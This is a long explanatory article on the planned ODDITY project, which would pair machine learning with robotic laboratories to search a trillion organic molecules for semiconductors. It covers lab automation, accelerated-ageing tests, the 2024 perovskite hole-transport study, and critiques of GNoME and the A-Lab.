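The order for each material can be small. A film 50 nanometres thick on one square centimetre contains about 6 micrograms of material, but coating wastes most of the ink. Coating one small glass plate typically takes 50 microlitres of ink at 20 milligrams per millilitre, which contains a milligram of material. After purity tests and losses, 20 milligrams of product is enough for perhaps a dozen plates.

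The robot takes the blocks from the stock, mixes them in a vial, and heats and stirs them. HI ERN's robots made 101 varied molecules this way for an earlier solar-cell study, according to Lab Manager. ODDITY's reversible reactions would add new steps, such as removing water and then stopping the exchange of blocks.

Purification is harder to automate, because each new molecule dissolves and crystallises differently, and some clog the tubes. HI ERN doesn't list it separately among its automated steps, so it isn't clear how much of this work people still do by hand. Even at 99.9% purity, a film of a molecule the size of spiro-OMeTAD contains about 6 × 10¹⁷ impurity molecules per cubic centimetre, usually many more than the charges moving through an undoped film. If the impurities trap charges, a good molecule will look bad in the model's training data.

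### From the powder to a measured cell

AMANDA can do the next steps, which i-MEET's *AMANDA Labtour* (2025) lists as solution preparation, coating, annealing (gentle heating to dry and settle the film) and measurement. In spin coating, a common method, the robot drops ink onto a plate and spins the plate at thousands of revolutions per minute, which spreads the ink into a thin film as the solvent evaporates. To test a hole-transport material fairly, the team has to keep every other layer of the cell the same.

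The robot next measures which wavelengths the film absorbs (its absorption spectrum) to check whether the predicted energy gap was about right. It can also measure how brightly the perovskite glows under a lamp. The glow is harder to interpret, because a weak one may mean that holes are passing into the new layer, as they should, or that they are recombining at the boundary and losing their energy.

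To measure the efficiency, the robot deposits a metal electrode in a vacuum chamber, puts the cell under standard light, and records the current as it varies the voltage. Perovskite cells often give different curves when the voltage rises and when it falls, so a careful test measures both, then holds the cell near its maximum power for a few minutes to measure its steady output.

AMANDA automatically stores all process settings in a central database, according to i-MEET. These records let researchers trace a strange result to, say, an old bottle of solvent. The database also preserves failed experiments, which chemists rarely publish but which are as necessary for the model as the successes.

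LineOne, AMANDA's production line for solar cells, was designed to test up to 272 device variations a day, according to *The evolution of Materials Acceleration Platforms*. It has run more slowly in practice. In *Elucidating the Full Potential of OPV Materials Utilizing a High-Throughput Robot-Based Platform*, Du, Lüer and colleagues used it to screen just over 100 variations for efficiency and stability under light. i-MEET's *Xiaoyan publishes automated OPV device processing and modelling on AMANDA in Joule* gives the time as 70 hours, which works out to about 34 variations a day. The best organic solar cell reached 14% efficiency, a respectable result for a robot at the time.

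A smaller robot in Erlangen, SPINBOT, specialises in spin coating. In 2023 Jiyun Zhang and colleagues combined it with Bayesian optimisation to improve perovskite films. Their best solar cell reached 21.6% efficiency.

### Why consistency matters as much as speed

Solar cells made by the same recipe never have exactly the same efficiency. If their efficiencies have a standard deviation of s, and the team wants to detect a difference of d between two materials with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), it needs about

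n = 8 × s² / d²

cells of each. For a difference of half a percentage point, a spread of 1 point requires 32 cells per material. A spread of 0.3 points requires only three. Reducing the spread to a third is therefore worth as much as a line that runs ten times faster.

A half-point difference is worth detecting. Hauch (2024), in *AMANDA*, estimates that emerging solar technologies improve by about 1.5 points a year, so half a point is about four months of progress for the whole field. A robot helps detect such small differences because it times each step the same way for every sample and doesn't tire. It can also repeat the same mistake in every sample, so the team should include a well-known reference material in every batch.

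### What people still do

The Erlangen researchers distinguish between two kinds of automated platform. Materials acceleration platforms make and characterise new materials. Device acceleration platforms improve the processing of materials already chosen, which is especially important for disordered semiconductors, according to *Self-driving AMADAP laboratory*. ODDITY needs both, because the standard recipe won't suit every new molecule.

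AMADAP is the Erlangen group's design for a laboratory that joins the two. FAU's *Automated Laboratories for Emerging Photovoltaics* still called it "proposed" in December 2024. The group is also still working on software that would let a robot choose its own settings. EnCN's *Project Optirob* describes a January 2026 to December 2027 project with the company SCIPRIOS to give a solar-cell robot an AI control system that uses its own measurements to decide which process settings to try.

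Other work suggests that the whole loop is within reach. In *Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells* (*Nature*, 2026), Gao, Lu and 21 colleagues, including Brabec, used active learning and quantum calculations to find promising molecules, and Bayesian optimisation to guide an automated platform that made the cells.

Even then, people have to refill the chemicals, clean the nozzles, repair the robots, decide what to search for and check the results. In KIT's *When the Lab Conducts Its Own Research* (2026), the biochemist Ute Schepers describes a laboratory for growing tissue in which scientists set a goal and the machines plan the experiments and order supplies from another automated laboratory on the campus. Researchers still check at fixed points that the system hasn't gone off track. For ODDITY, the most useful check would be to have a chemist examine any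 molecule with a surprisingly good result before the model learns from it.

### Which laboratories will ODDITY use?

The plan that Jülich outlines on idw doesn't assign the laboratory work to a particular robot, so it is not yet clear which machines will do it. Brabec's in Erlangen are the obvious choice, since he coordinates the project and they already make both molecules and cells. However, that is an inference from his earlier work, and it doesn't show how much time ODDITY would get on them.

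KIT has a newer candidate, the Energy Materials Acceleration Platform (E-MAP), which it announced on 23 September 2026, seven weeks before the ERC award, in a press release by Bauer (2026), *Self-Driving Lab Speeds Up Materials Development*. According to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*, E-MAP is meant to investigate and develop thousands of material variants, mainly for thin-film solar cells and other devices that work with light.

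According to KIT's *Materials Discovery*, E-MAP uses industrial robots inside a sealed glovebox to prepare inks, coat films and measure them, and researchers can connect their own instruments. A system of tiny channels produces the semiconductor inks, including water-based ones. E-MAP would suit the testing half of ODDITY's work, but KIT doesn't mention synthesizing new organic molecules, so another laboratory would probably have to supply them.

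There is no established connection between E-MAP and ODDITY. KIT doesn't mention the project in its description of the platform. Friederich is at KIT, but that isn't evidence of a connection, because the institute has 21 self-driving laboratories in fields from medicine to microelectronics. These laboratories belong to a network within the Helmholtz Association, of which Jülich is also a member, so it would be natural for the team to share equipment if it wanted to.

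### Testing 31,000 molecules out of a trillion

Making and testing 100 new molecules a week would be ambitious, and nobody has promised that rate. The table shows how many molecules the team could make and test in six years at that rate and two others, and how much of the €9.7 million grant would be available for each molecule if the team spent it on nothing else.

| New molecules a week | Total in six years | Share of a trillion | Grant money per molecule |
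|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,120 | 1 in 320 million | €3,100 |
| 100 | 31,200 | 1 in 32 million | €310 |
| 1,000 | 312,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | €31 |

At 100 molecules a week, the team would test about three in every 100 million. It would have €310 for each molecule tested, to cover salaries, chemicals, repairs and the search itself. Money may therefore run out before the robots reach their limit, unless other budgets pay for much of the laboratory work.

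Synthesis and purification will probably limit how fast ODDITY can test materials, because it needs a new molecule each time. The number of devices a robot makes can therefore be misleading. Researchers in Erlangen have produced 3,750 solar cells in a single coating run by gradually varying the thickness of a layer across a strip and the proportions of its ingredients along it. This method is excellent for optimising a recipe, but all the cells used the same materials.

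With so few tests, success depends almost entirely on how the molecules are chosen. If one molecule in a billion is good enough, 31,200 random picks would have about one chance in 32,000 of including one. To find ten, the team would need a list in which good molecules are 320,000 times more common than in the whole library.

With the exceptionally accurate model in the earlier example, which wrongly passed one bad molecule in 100,000, the team would find about three good molecules in six years. Robots ten times as fast would raise that to 28. The stricter cut-off in the same example left a list of about 10,100 molecules, 100 of them good, and the team could test the whole list in just under two years. Better selection would help more than faster robots in this case, but the team needs plenty of measurements to improve selection.

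Testing each molecule properly also takes more than one cell. With ten processing recipes per molecule, 100 molecules require 1,000 device variations. LineOne could produce those in four days at its design speed, or in a month at the pace of the study by Du and colleagues. If the team tries only one recipe and half the good molecules need a different one, it will discard that half.

As AI makes it easier to propose molecules, testing them becomes the bottleneck. A team that can generate millions of candidates but test only hundreds will leave nearly all of them untested.

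### Why ageing tests are hard to speed up

A robot can measure a cell's efficiency in minutes, but not 25 years of wear, so researchers speed up ageing with heat, strong light and damp air. HI ERN has equipment for all three, including lamps up to 500 times as bright as the sun.

Heat speeds up a chemical reaction by a factor of

exp[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the reaction's energy barrier, R is the gas constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher absolute temperatures. The table shows how long a test at 85 °C must last to match 25 years at a steady 45 °C.

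| Energy barrier (kJ/mol) | Speed-up at 85 °C | Test time equal to 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 times | 3 years |
| 75 | 24 times | 13 months |
| 100 | 68 times | 4.4 months |

Nobody knows the barrier for a new molecule in advance. Researchers can estimate it by ageing cells at several temperatures, but they then need a set of cells for each temperature. A cell can also fail in several ways, each with a different barrier, and the main cause of failure at 85 °C may not be the main cause on a roof.

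A hotter test would be quicker but could cause damage that would never occur in normal use. Spiro-OMeTAD softens at around 120 °C, or at a lower temperature when it contains additives, and its molecules can then move and crystallise. Methylammonium lead iodide, a common perovskite, switches to a different crystal structure at about 55 °C, so a test at 85 °C ages a different structure from the one in a cool panel.

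Testing with bright light has a similar problem. In central Germany, 25 years of daylight add up to about 27,500 hours of full sun, which a lamp of 500 suns could deliver in 55 hours. That is a complete test if damage is proportional to the total light, but if the rate of damage grows only with the square root of the brightness, the test takes seven weeks. Light that strong also delivers 50 watts per square centimetre, several times as much as a kitchen hob, which makes it difficult to keep the cell cool. Some perovskite cells partly recover in the dark, which a test under constant light can't detect.

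Short tests can also rank materials incorrectly, because many organic cells lose efficiency quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose material A loses 10% of its initial efficiency in the first 100 hours and then one percentage point every 1,000 hours, while material B loses two points every 1,000 hours from the start. After 1,000 hours, B looks far better because it has lost 2% and A about 11%. After 20,000 hours, B has lost 40% and A about 30%.

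Long tests also take up laboratory space. If the laboratory tested 100 new molecules a week for 1,000 hours each, or six weeks, it would have 600 molecules under the lamps at any time. With six cells of each, that is 3,600 cells. The model would also have to select the next 600 molecules without the ageing results from the first ones.

Machine learning may help by finding early signs of later failure. i-MEET reports promising accuracy in using the LineOne data to predict efficiency and stability under light, but those predictions covered variations in processing, and a new molecule may fail in a new way. It would be more dependable to give every molecule a short test and only the best five each week the full 1,000 hours. That would cut the number of cells under the lamps from 3,600 to 180 and still provide long-term data on about 1,500 molecules over six years. The short test would also reject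 materials like A, so the team should occasionally give the long test to a few molecules that did badly in the short one.

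## The team's earlier test: finding a better layer for perovskite solar cells

Brabec and Friederich have already tried much of this approach on a smaller scale. In *Inverse design workflow discovers hole-transport materials tailored for perovskite solar cells* (*Science*, December 2024), Wu, Torresi and colleagues started with about a million possible molecules, made 149 of them and used the best in a solar cell with an efficiency of 26.2%. Brabec and Friederich are among the paper's 22 authors, but McCulloch isn't.

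### A million molecules from 1,982 blocks

Every molecule in the library has a central block, A, with a copy of the same end block, B, on each side. The chemists joined them by Suzuki coupling, the palladium reaction that Burke's automated system also uses. They considered any commercially available block that met two conditions. The bromine on A and the boron group on B had to be attached to an aromatic ring, and B could have only one reactive group, because otherwise the blocks would keep linking up into a polymer. That left 1,132 A blocks and 850 B blocks, which give

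1,132 × 850 = 962,200 molecules

The team randomly picked 13,000 of these molecules, or 1.4%, for calculations. They used a fast approximate method to work out each molecule's shape, then used DFT to calculate its HOMO and LUMO energies and its dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed. They also added simpler features, such as estimated solubility and the number of nitrogen atoms. A graph neural network would usually need far more examples than the team could make.

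### Making and testing the first 101

For the first round, the team wanted blocks from across the whole range. They selected 33 A blocks and 13 B blocks using an algorithm called Kennard–Stone, which repeatedly adds the block least like those already chosen. They added a few more by hand because earlier studies had found that those blocks worked well.

Making all 429 pairings would have taken too long, so the team planned to combine 30 A blocks with two B blocks, and four A blocks with one of those two and the other B blocks. The plan covered 107 different molecules, and they ended up with 101.

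In *Discovering One Molecule Out of a Million*, the preprint of the study, Wu, Torresi and colleagues (2024) report that they aimed to make about 100 milligrams of each molecule. They heated the ingredients, including twice as much B as the reaction needs, in a microwave reactor at 90 °C for half an hour, then filtered and recrystallised the product. The partly automated platform could produce and characterise 24 molecules a week, but someone still had to remove the watery layer from each vial with a pipette.

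The team built 6 to 12 solar cells with each molecule, using a standard recipe, and took their average efficiency as the data point. Every batch also included reference cells with PTAA, a commercial hole-transport polymer. Dividing each result by the reference corrected for differences between batches and let the researchers improve the perovskite recipe during the study without making the earlier data useless. For the ten molecules whose batches they compared, efficiency varied by less than 3% between batches, or about 0.6 percentage points for a 21% cell.

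These were inverted cells, in which the hole-transport layer is deposited first and the perovskite grows on top of it. The molecule can therefore affect how the perovskite crystallises as well as how easily holes leave it. None of the single-molecule calculations modelled this directly, so the learned model had to infer it from the measurements.

### Two rounds of predictions

The researchers compared five kinds of model on the 101 results and found that the simple ones did about equally well. They chose a Gaussian process, which bases its prediction for a new molecule on measured molecules with similar features and gives larger uncertainties for molecules unlike those measured. These uncertainty estimates made it suitable for Bayesian optimisation, and the researchers selected molecules by the upper confidence bound.

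The first 24 molecules they made this way were generally better than the original 101, and six beat the PTAA reference. Two did much worse than predicted, which the team attributed to impurities, poor solubility or ink that didn't spread well. For the next 24, the researchers gave more weight to uncertainty. The average efficiency stayed about as high, but none beat the previous best in the standard test.

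The preprint's title refers to one molecule out of a million, which makes the search sound larger than it was. A million is the number of molecules chemists could have made from the catalogue, but the 48 new molecules in the laboratory search came from a pool of 50 A blocks and 19 B blocks, which give 950 symmetrical combinations. Machine learning recommended most of the blocks added after the first round, but the researchers also considered which ones they could get, chose relatives of blocks that had done well, and picked some at random.

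### The 26.2% cell and its rivals

With the standard recipe, the better molecules gave efficiencies of up to about 21%. The team then chose three promising ones and adjusted the rest of the cell to suit them, which raised the efficiency to between 23.5% and 24.3%. After further changes to the perovskite and the electron-transport layer, the best cells with three of the new molecules reached 26.2%, 25.4% and 25.2%.

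The 26.2% cell used the molecule A1090B769. The cell's certified efficiency is 25.9%, which is safer to compare with other laboratories' records. The main alternative was MeO-2PACz, a small molecule that attaches to the electrode in a layer about one molecule thick. The last column of the table gives the product of the reported voltage, current and fill factor as a check.

| Hole-transport material | Voltage (V) | Current (mA/cm²) | Fill factor | Reported efficiency | Product of the three |
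|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1090B769 | 1.195 | 26.0 | 84% | 26.2% (certified 25.9%) | 26.1% |
| MeO-2PACz | 1.165 | 25.6 | 80% | 24.6% | 23.9% |
| PTAA | 1.105 | 24.0 | 82.4% | – | 21.9% |

The reported numbers for MeO-2PACz are inconsistent. An efficiency of 24.6% would require a fill factor of about 82.5%, which differs from the reported one by more than rounding can explain. The preprint gives the efficiency as about 24%. The new molecule's lead is therefore 1.6 points if the 24.6% figure is right and about 2.3 if the other three numbers are. Either would be a substantial gain, more than a year of progress at the rate Hauch estimates.

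However, the comparison is biased towards the new molecule. The researchers adjusted the final recipe to suit their own materials, then used it for MeO-2PACz as well. A recipe developed for MeO-2PACz might have narrowed the gap. A fairer test would have given each material the same number of optimisation attempts and compared averages over many cells instead of the best ones.

The winner, A1090B769, was also a surprise because it came from the second round of predictions, which had produced no new best in the standard test. The team had tried individual recipes on 20 molecules to see whether they would change the ranking, and found a negligible effect on the overall trend in efficiency. That supports using one recipe to separate good molecules from bad ones, but it is weaker support for using it to choose among the best few, where small changes in rank matter most. ODDITY would do well to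 optimise the cells for several leading candidates before dropping any of them.

### Which features mattered

The most important features in the team's analysis were the molecule's purity, its HOMO energy, the gap between its HOMO and LUMO, and the presence of a tertiary amine, a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbon atoms. The amine was often triphenylamine, in which the nitrogen is bonded to three benzene rings. Wu and colleagues sorted the molecules by the position of this group. The HOMO values in the table are depths, so a larger number means a lower HOMO.

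| Position of triphenylamine | HOMO depth (eV) | Cell efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1–6.1 | 5–14% |
| At the ends | 4.3–5.2 | 13–20% |
| In the centre | 4.9–5.7 | 15–21% |

A likely explanation is that triphenylamine raises the HOMO. The HOMO is often too low without triphenylamine and can be too high with one group at each end. A single group in the centre gives a value in between. The researchers also found that the end blocks should pull electrons away from the centre. Oxygen, sulphur or similar atoms in those blocks may also help by repairing defects on the perovskite's surface.

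Requiring triphenylamine in the right place cut the 962,200 molecules to about 5,800, and requiring suitable end blocks cut those to about 460. A chemist can apply these rules without running DFT, using a measure of polarity that is free to look up in PubChem.

The advice isn't entirely new. Wu and colleagues write that chemists often overlook tertiary amines, but PTAA and spiro-OMeTAD both contain them, and the preprint cites two reviews on this family of hole-transport materials. The model did find finer patterns within the family. For example, one central block beat the usual favourite when both had the same end block, which the researchers couldn't easily explain from chemical intuition.

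The finding about purity may be the most useful for ODDITY. In this test, impurities had an effect comparable to that of the molecule's electronic properties. Unless ODDITY removes the incomplete molecules that reversible reactions leave behind, its models will partly learn which products are easy to purify.

The team also tested whether quick measurements could improve the predictions. They measured how brightly the perovskite glowed on each new layer, how fast the glow faded and how well water spread over the film. Some of these measurements were related to efficiency, but adding them didn't make the predictions significantly better, so they couldn't replace building the whole cell.

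### How good were the predictions?

In tests on randomly chosen molecules, one of the team's models had an R² of about 0.5, meaning it explained about half the variation in efficiency. For a stricter test, the researchers took one molecule at a time and removed its A and B blocks from the training data, so that the model had not been trained on either block. On this test, R² fell to about 0.3.

The typical error of a prediction is roughly √(1 − R²) times the spread of the real values. If efficiencies have a standard deviation of 4 points, a model with an R² of 0.3 has a typical error of 3.3 points, which is only slightly better than always guessing the average. A simpler model with eight features did better in the strict test, with an R² of 0.46, but one of those features is purity, which nobody can know before making the molecule.

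A weak model can still be useful for choosing which molecules to make. If the real and predicted efficiencies follow bell curves, using a model with an R² of 0.3 to pick the top 24 of 950 molecules should give a group that averages 1.3 standard deviations above the rest, or about 5 points in this example. The results of the later rounds are therefore believable even though the model predicted individual efficiencies poorly.

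It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from the model. Wu and colleagues present the improvement as evidence that machine learning beats random sampling, but they had no random selection from the enlarged pool to compare with. The first 101 molecules are an imperfect substitute because the researchers chose them for variety and included blocks with a good record.

The team did not compare the model's choices with an expert's either. A simple chart of the first 101 results already showed the advantage of central triphenylamine, as the paper notes before it introduces any machine learning. A chemist who saw that chart could have put triphenylamine in the centre of the next 24 molecules and might have done just as well, but might also have missed A1090B769. The team could have tested this by splitting each batch of 24 into eight molecules chosen by the model, eight chosen by a chemist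 who had seen the same data and eight chosen at random.

In any case, much of the success came from the first round. It produced two-thirds of all the molecules made, and testing the same central block with 13 different ends revealed the most important pattern. ODDITY could easily copy this part of the design.

### Six weeks of ageing

A cell with the new material kept at least 80% of its initial efficiency for more than 1,000 hours at 65 °C, under constant light and while delivering its maximum power. This is a demanding test for a perovskite cell and more informative than storing it in the dark. But losing up to 20% in six weeks would be much too fast for a solar panel, unless the test greatly accelerates ageing.

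If the main cause of damage has an energy barrier of 75 kilojoules per mole, 1,000 hours at 65 °C correspond to about 5,400 hours at 45 °C. That is as much full sun as a panel in central Germany receives in five years. The true figure could be several times higher or lower because nobody has established the barrier. The paper gives no matching lifetime for MeO-2PACz, so it doesn't show that the new molecule lasts longer.

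The search optimised only efficiency, without accounting for stability. Wu and colleagues call stability equally important and say they were preparing to optimise both together. They name cost, toxicity and recyclability as possible aims for later searches.

### What happened next

Researchers linked to the 2024 study have since used similar methods on other parts of the cell. Sang Il Seok of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, a senior author of that study, also co-wrote Kim (2026), *Data-Driven Discovery of Quaternary Ammonium Interlayers*. It combines active learning with Bayesian optimisation to find thin layers that reduce losses where the perovskite meets adjacent layers. The 2026 *Nature* paper by Gao, Brabec and others automated more of the process by using a robotic platform to make the cells.

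Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Design of Self-Assembled Monolayers for High-Efficiency Perovskite Solar Cells*, used machine learning to design a hole-transport molecule that forms a single layer on nickel oxide. They described molecules by their fragments, as a model for ODDITY's kit might. Their best cell reached 26.21% efficiency, almost exactly the 2024 result, with a different molecule and model. This suggests that the general approach works for other teams, though it doesn't replicate the earlier search.

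It isn't clear whether an independent laboratory has made A1090B769 and repeated the 26.2% result. At least some researchers still use its older rival, MeO-2PACz, which is easy to buy and has years of published data behind it. *From Literature to Lab* (2026), a study in which a language model helps choose materials for perovskite cells, used MeO-2PACz as the hole-transport layer, with a perovskite of the same composition as the one on which A1090B769 had outperformed it. There is also enough interest in the whole class of materials that Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Designing Efficient Inverted Perovskite Solar Cells with Self-Assembled Monolayer Hole Transport Layers*.

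### Efficiency records have moved on

The certified 25.9% was slightly below the 2024 record for a perovskite cell with a single absorber, which a timeline from the news site KarmActive lists as 26.7%. Solarbe Global reports that a team led by Soochow University in China later reached a certified 27.3% with a 0.1 cm² cell and 26.9% with a 1 cm² cell. The Chinese company SolaEon then announced 27.87%, according to pv magazine.

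In March 2026 another Chinese company, Huarou PV, reported a certified efficiency of 27.98%, just above the silicon record at the time, 27.9% (Peleg, 2026, *Huarou PV claims single-junction perovskite efficiency of 27.98%*). Silicon retook the lead in September, when the manufacturer Longi reached 28.29% (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). The 2024 cell is now about two percentage points behind the best perovskite cells, which are about five points below the theoretical limit.

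Tandem cells, which stack two absorbers to use more of the spectrum, can reach higher efficiencies. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes one with a perovskite layer above an organic one and a certified efficiency of 28.04%. It kept 90% of its efficiency after 625 hours of light. Part of the improvement came from an organic additive that slows the separation of iodine and bromine in the perovskite. Light then changes the additive into a second molecule that also slows the separation. A search based on the original molecule's HOMO energy would have been unlikely to predict this.

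All these cells are tiny. Those in the 2024 study had an area of 0.08 square centimetres, about the size of a lentil. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports on a panel of 2.81 square metres, 350,000 times as large. Its efficiency of 19.6% is 2.56 points above the previous best for comparable panels, but far below that of the small cells. The same partners had reached 23.5% on a square 30 centimetres across. A hole-transport material for real panels has to form an even layer over the whole surface, which the 2024 study did not test.

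### A library a million times larger

ODDITY keeps the loop of predicting, making, testing and retraining, but it changes almost everything around it.

| | 2024 study | ODDITY |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 962,200 molecules | 1 trillion molecules |
| Parts | 1,982 commercial blocks | Thousands of blocks, hundreds of side chains |
| Joining reaction | Suzuki coupling, permanent | Reversible, not yet named |
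| Molecules made | 149 | Not announced |
| Purpose | One layer of one type of solar cell | Several applications |

The millionfold increase, to a trillion molecules, would take only slightly more than twice as many blocks if the two ends of each molecule could differ and there were 200 side chains to choose from. With different ends, the blocks from the 2024 study would already give 409 million combinations, and the side chains would raise that to 82 billion. But the 2024 chemists could make both bonds in one flask because the ends were identical. With two different end blocks in the flask, they would have got a mixture, even though Suzuki bonds are permanent.

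Testing can't grow nearly as fast. The earlier team made about one in 6,500 of the molecules in its library. At the same rate of 24 a week, ODDITY would make about 7,500 in six years, or one in 130 million. The design rules from 2024 kept about one molecule in 2,100, and a filter that strict would still leave 480 million candidates out of a trillion, far too many to make at that rate.

ODDITY's predictions would also have to identify exceptional materials, which are the reason to search a trillion molecules. In the 2024 study, good molecules were common enough that six of the first 24 recommendations beat the PTAA reference, and a model with an R² between 0.3 and 0.5 was adequate for finding them. ODDITY could find similarly good materials in a library of any size, but the study provides no evidence on whether a model trained on a few hundred films can identify exceptional ones.

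The test is more encouraging for new applications. At full speed, the platform could make 149 molecules in just over six weeks, so a first set of training data for a transistor or a light detector needn't take years, provided the team has a reliable way to build and test the device. Each application will need its own measurements, though, because a model trained to predict the efficiency of a perovskite cell also learns patterns specific to that cell, which may be of little use for a transistor.

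## What other AI-led searches have delivered

An AI-led search is better judged by how many of its predicted materials have been made, how many turned out as predicted and how many found a use than by the number predicted, which reports often put first. Wu and colleagues' search for hole-transport materials produced working solar cells, but several better-known searches have not reached that stage.

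### A search for laser materials in five laboratories

The search organised most like ODDITY was for organic laser emitters, which are molecules that amplify light. In a laser, a photon passing an excited molecule makes the molecule release a second, identical photon. Few organic molecules do this well enough to be worth building into a device.

Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues published the search in *Science* in May 2024. They assembled molecules from building blocks by Suzuki coupling, and planning software in the cloud chose which combinations to make next. According to the preprint, *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), the synthesis robots were at several sites, and each site could start new orders when it was ready instead of waiting for the slowest.

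Six teams in five laboratories found at least 21 top-performing candidates in two months, according to the Acceleration Consortium's 2024 announcement of the *Science* paper “Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery”. The University of Toronto, where the consortium is based, says that only 10 to 20 new candidates had been found in the previous few decades.

That is a remarkable acceleration, but the candidates still had to be tested in devices. The robots measured the molecules in solution, where they are far apart. In a solid film, an excited molecule can lose its energy to a neighbour before it emits light. So chemists in Vancouver made gram quantities and sent them to Japan, where the team built thin-film devices and confirmed that the material amplified light very well. Going from solution to film took a new and much larger synthesis, because a gram is 50 times the 20 milligrams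 that would be enough for an ordinary solar-cell test.

ODDITY's three groups also work in different cities. The laser study suggests they don't need to put all their equipment in one place, as long as they share a database and can post powders to each other.

A later preprint, *Closed-Loop AI Enables Organic Continuous-Wave Laser*, describes a search of 801,801 structures that led to an organic thin film emitting laser light continuously for several hours. No organic film had done this before. The film began to lase at 0.202 milliwatts of light per square centimetre, about one five-hundredth of the intensity of the standard sunlight used to test solar cells. Organic lasers normally need far stronger light, often in short pulses, so another laboratory should repeat this measurement.

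### Thirty molecules and an explanation

Angello, Friday and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop transfer enables artificial intelligence to yield chemical knowledge*, looked for light-absorbing molecules that last. They chose three donor blocks (which give up electrons easily), 100 acceptor blocks (which attract electrons) and seven bridges to connect the two, though some molecules had no bridge. This gave 2,200 possible molecules. ODDITY's planned library is about 450 million times larger.

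Each molecule's score was the overlap between its absorption and the solar spectrum, multiplied by the time it took to lose 20% of its absorbance under constant light. Bayesian optimisation picked molecules in batches of six, ranging from those predicted to score well to those whose predicted scores were least certain. Each had up to ten similar molecules as back-ups.

The back-ups were necessary because the synthesis worked for only about 60% of the recommended molecules. That rate covers only the coupling that attached the acceptor. The researchers had prepared the donor–bridge halves separately, after early tests showed that the second coupling was much less predictable than the first. If each of three links in an ODDITY molecule worked 60% of the time, chemists could make only 22% of the library.

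After five rounds and 30 molecules, the average score of the best five had risen by more than 500% and levelled off. The researchers stopped and tried to find out why some molecules lasted longer. They calculated 114 features for each molecule and tested every pair as a predictor. This meant fitting 12,996 models to 30 data points, so some will fit by chance.

Angello and colleagues therefore made 14 more molecules, seven that their best model ranked at the top and seven it ranked at the bottom. The first group averaged 165 and the second 97, a difference that would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. One of the bottom seven did surprisingly well, so the model, which was trained on 30 examples, can miss good molecules. The test was worth doing, and the ODDITY team should reserve some of its synthesis capacity for similar tests.

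The explanation involves triplet states, long-lived excited states that give a molecule more time to react and break down. Chemists had mostly looked at the lowest triplet state, but in this study the number of triplet states around 4.0 electronvolts was a much better predictor. The solvent, chlorobenzene, has a triplet state at 4.1 electronvolts, so it could pass energy to molecules with a triplet state at nearly the same level.

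To test this idea, the researchers changed the solvent. Three molecules were 90–150% more stable in toluene, which has a triplet state at a similar energy but is less chemically reactive. Their stability rose another 10–100% in decane, whose triplet states are too high in energy to reach. A compound that drains energy from triplet states improved stability by 20% when the researchers added it to the chlorobenzene, but attaching it directly to their best molecule cut stability by 75%.

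These experiments are convincing, but part of what made a molecule stable was how it interacted with a solvent that a finished solar panel doesn't contain. Angello and colleagues deliberately avoided films to keep the problem simple, and they expect high triplet states to matter in other mixtures too. Still, the solvent's role is a warning for ODDITY, because molecules ranked by their stability in solution might rank quite differently in a film next to a perovskite.

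The lifetimes were also short. Given the overlaps in the 14-molecule test, a molecule with a score of 165 lost a fifth of its absorbance in roughly 18 to 30 hours. A dry, sealed film should last longer, but these data don't show how much longer.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Searches in inorganic chemistry have predicted the largest numbers of materials. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which introduced GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). They generated candidate crystals by swapping elements in known structures, among other methods, used graph networks to pick those likely to be stable, checked these with DFT, and retrained the networks on the results.

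A crystal counts as stable here if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. GNoME produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known compounds, and 381,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. About 48,000 stable crystals were known before.

Other researchers had made 736 of the 381,000 predicted crystals, about one in 500, without following GNoME's suggestions. Their work is a good check on the predictions but did not result from them.

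Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, solid-state chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went through the list in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that combined "novelty, credibility, and utility". Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out almost any practical use. They also argued that a compound shouldn't be called a material until someone has shown that it is useful.

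Google DeepMind stood by the paper and said that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. Both sides can be right, since the calculations may be accurate for most of the 381,000 materials, and a chemist looking for a better battery may still find almost nothing on the list worth investigating. The search was for stable materials rather than materials suited to a particular use. ODDITY's plan to start from a function avoids this problem, but it depends on predictions that are much harder to make than predictions of stability.

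### The A-Lab and the problem of shared sites

On the same day, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Berkeley reported on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. When a recipe failed, the software tried to find a better one. The targets came from calculations, including some by Google DeepMind. According to the original paper, the A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

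Critics soon questioned the X-ray analysis. In a 2024 article in *PRX Energy*, Josh Leeman and colleagues, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, examined all the claimed products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated fits to the X-ray data were poor, and about two-thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals.

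Disorder in this sense means that two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The computer assumes that each has its own positions. But random mixing increases entropy, which hot materials favour. For two elements in equal amounts, it lowers the free energy by

k_BT × ln 2

per shared position, or about 76 millielectronvolts at 1,000 °C. Unless the ordered crystal has an energy advantage at least that large, the elements will tend to mix in the furnace. The predicted energies leave this effect out because they apply to absolute zero. The two versions can also have very similar X-ray patterns, so software that expects the ordered one may report a success.

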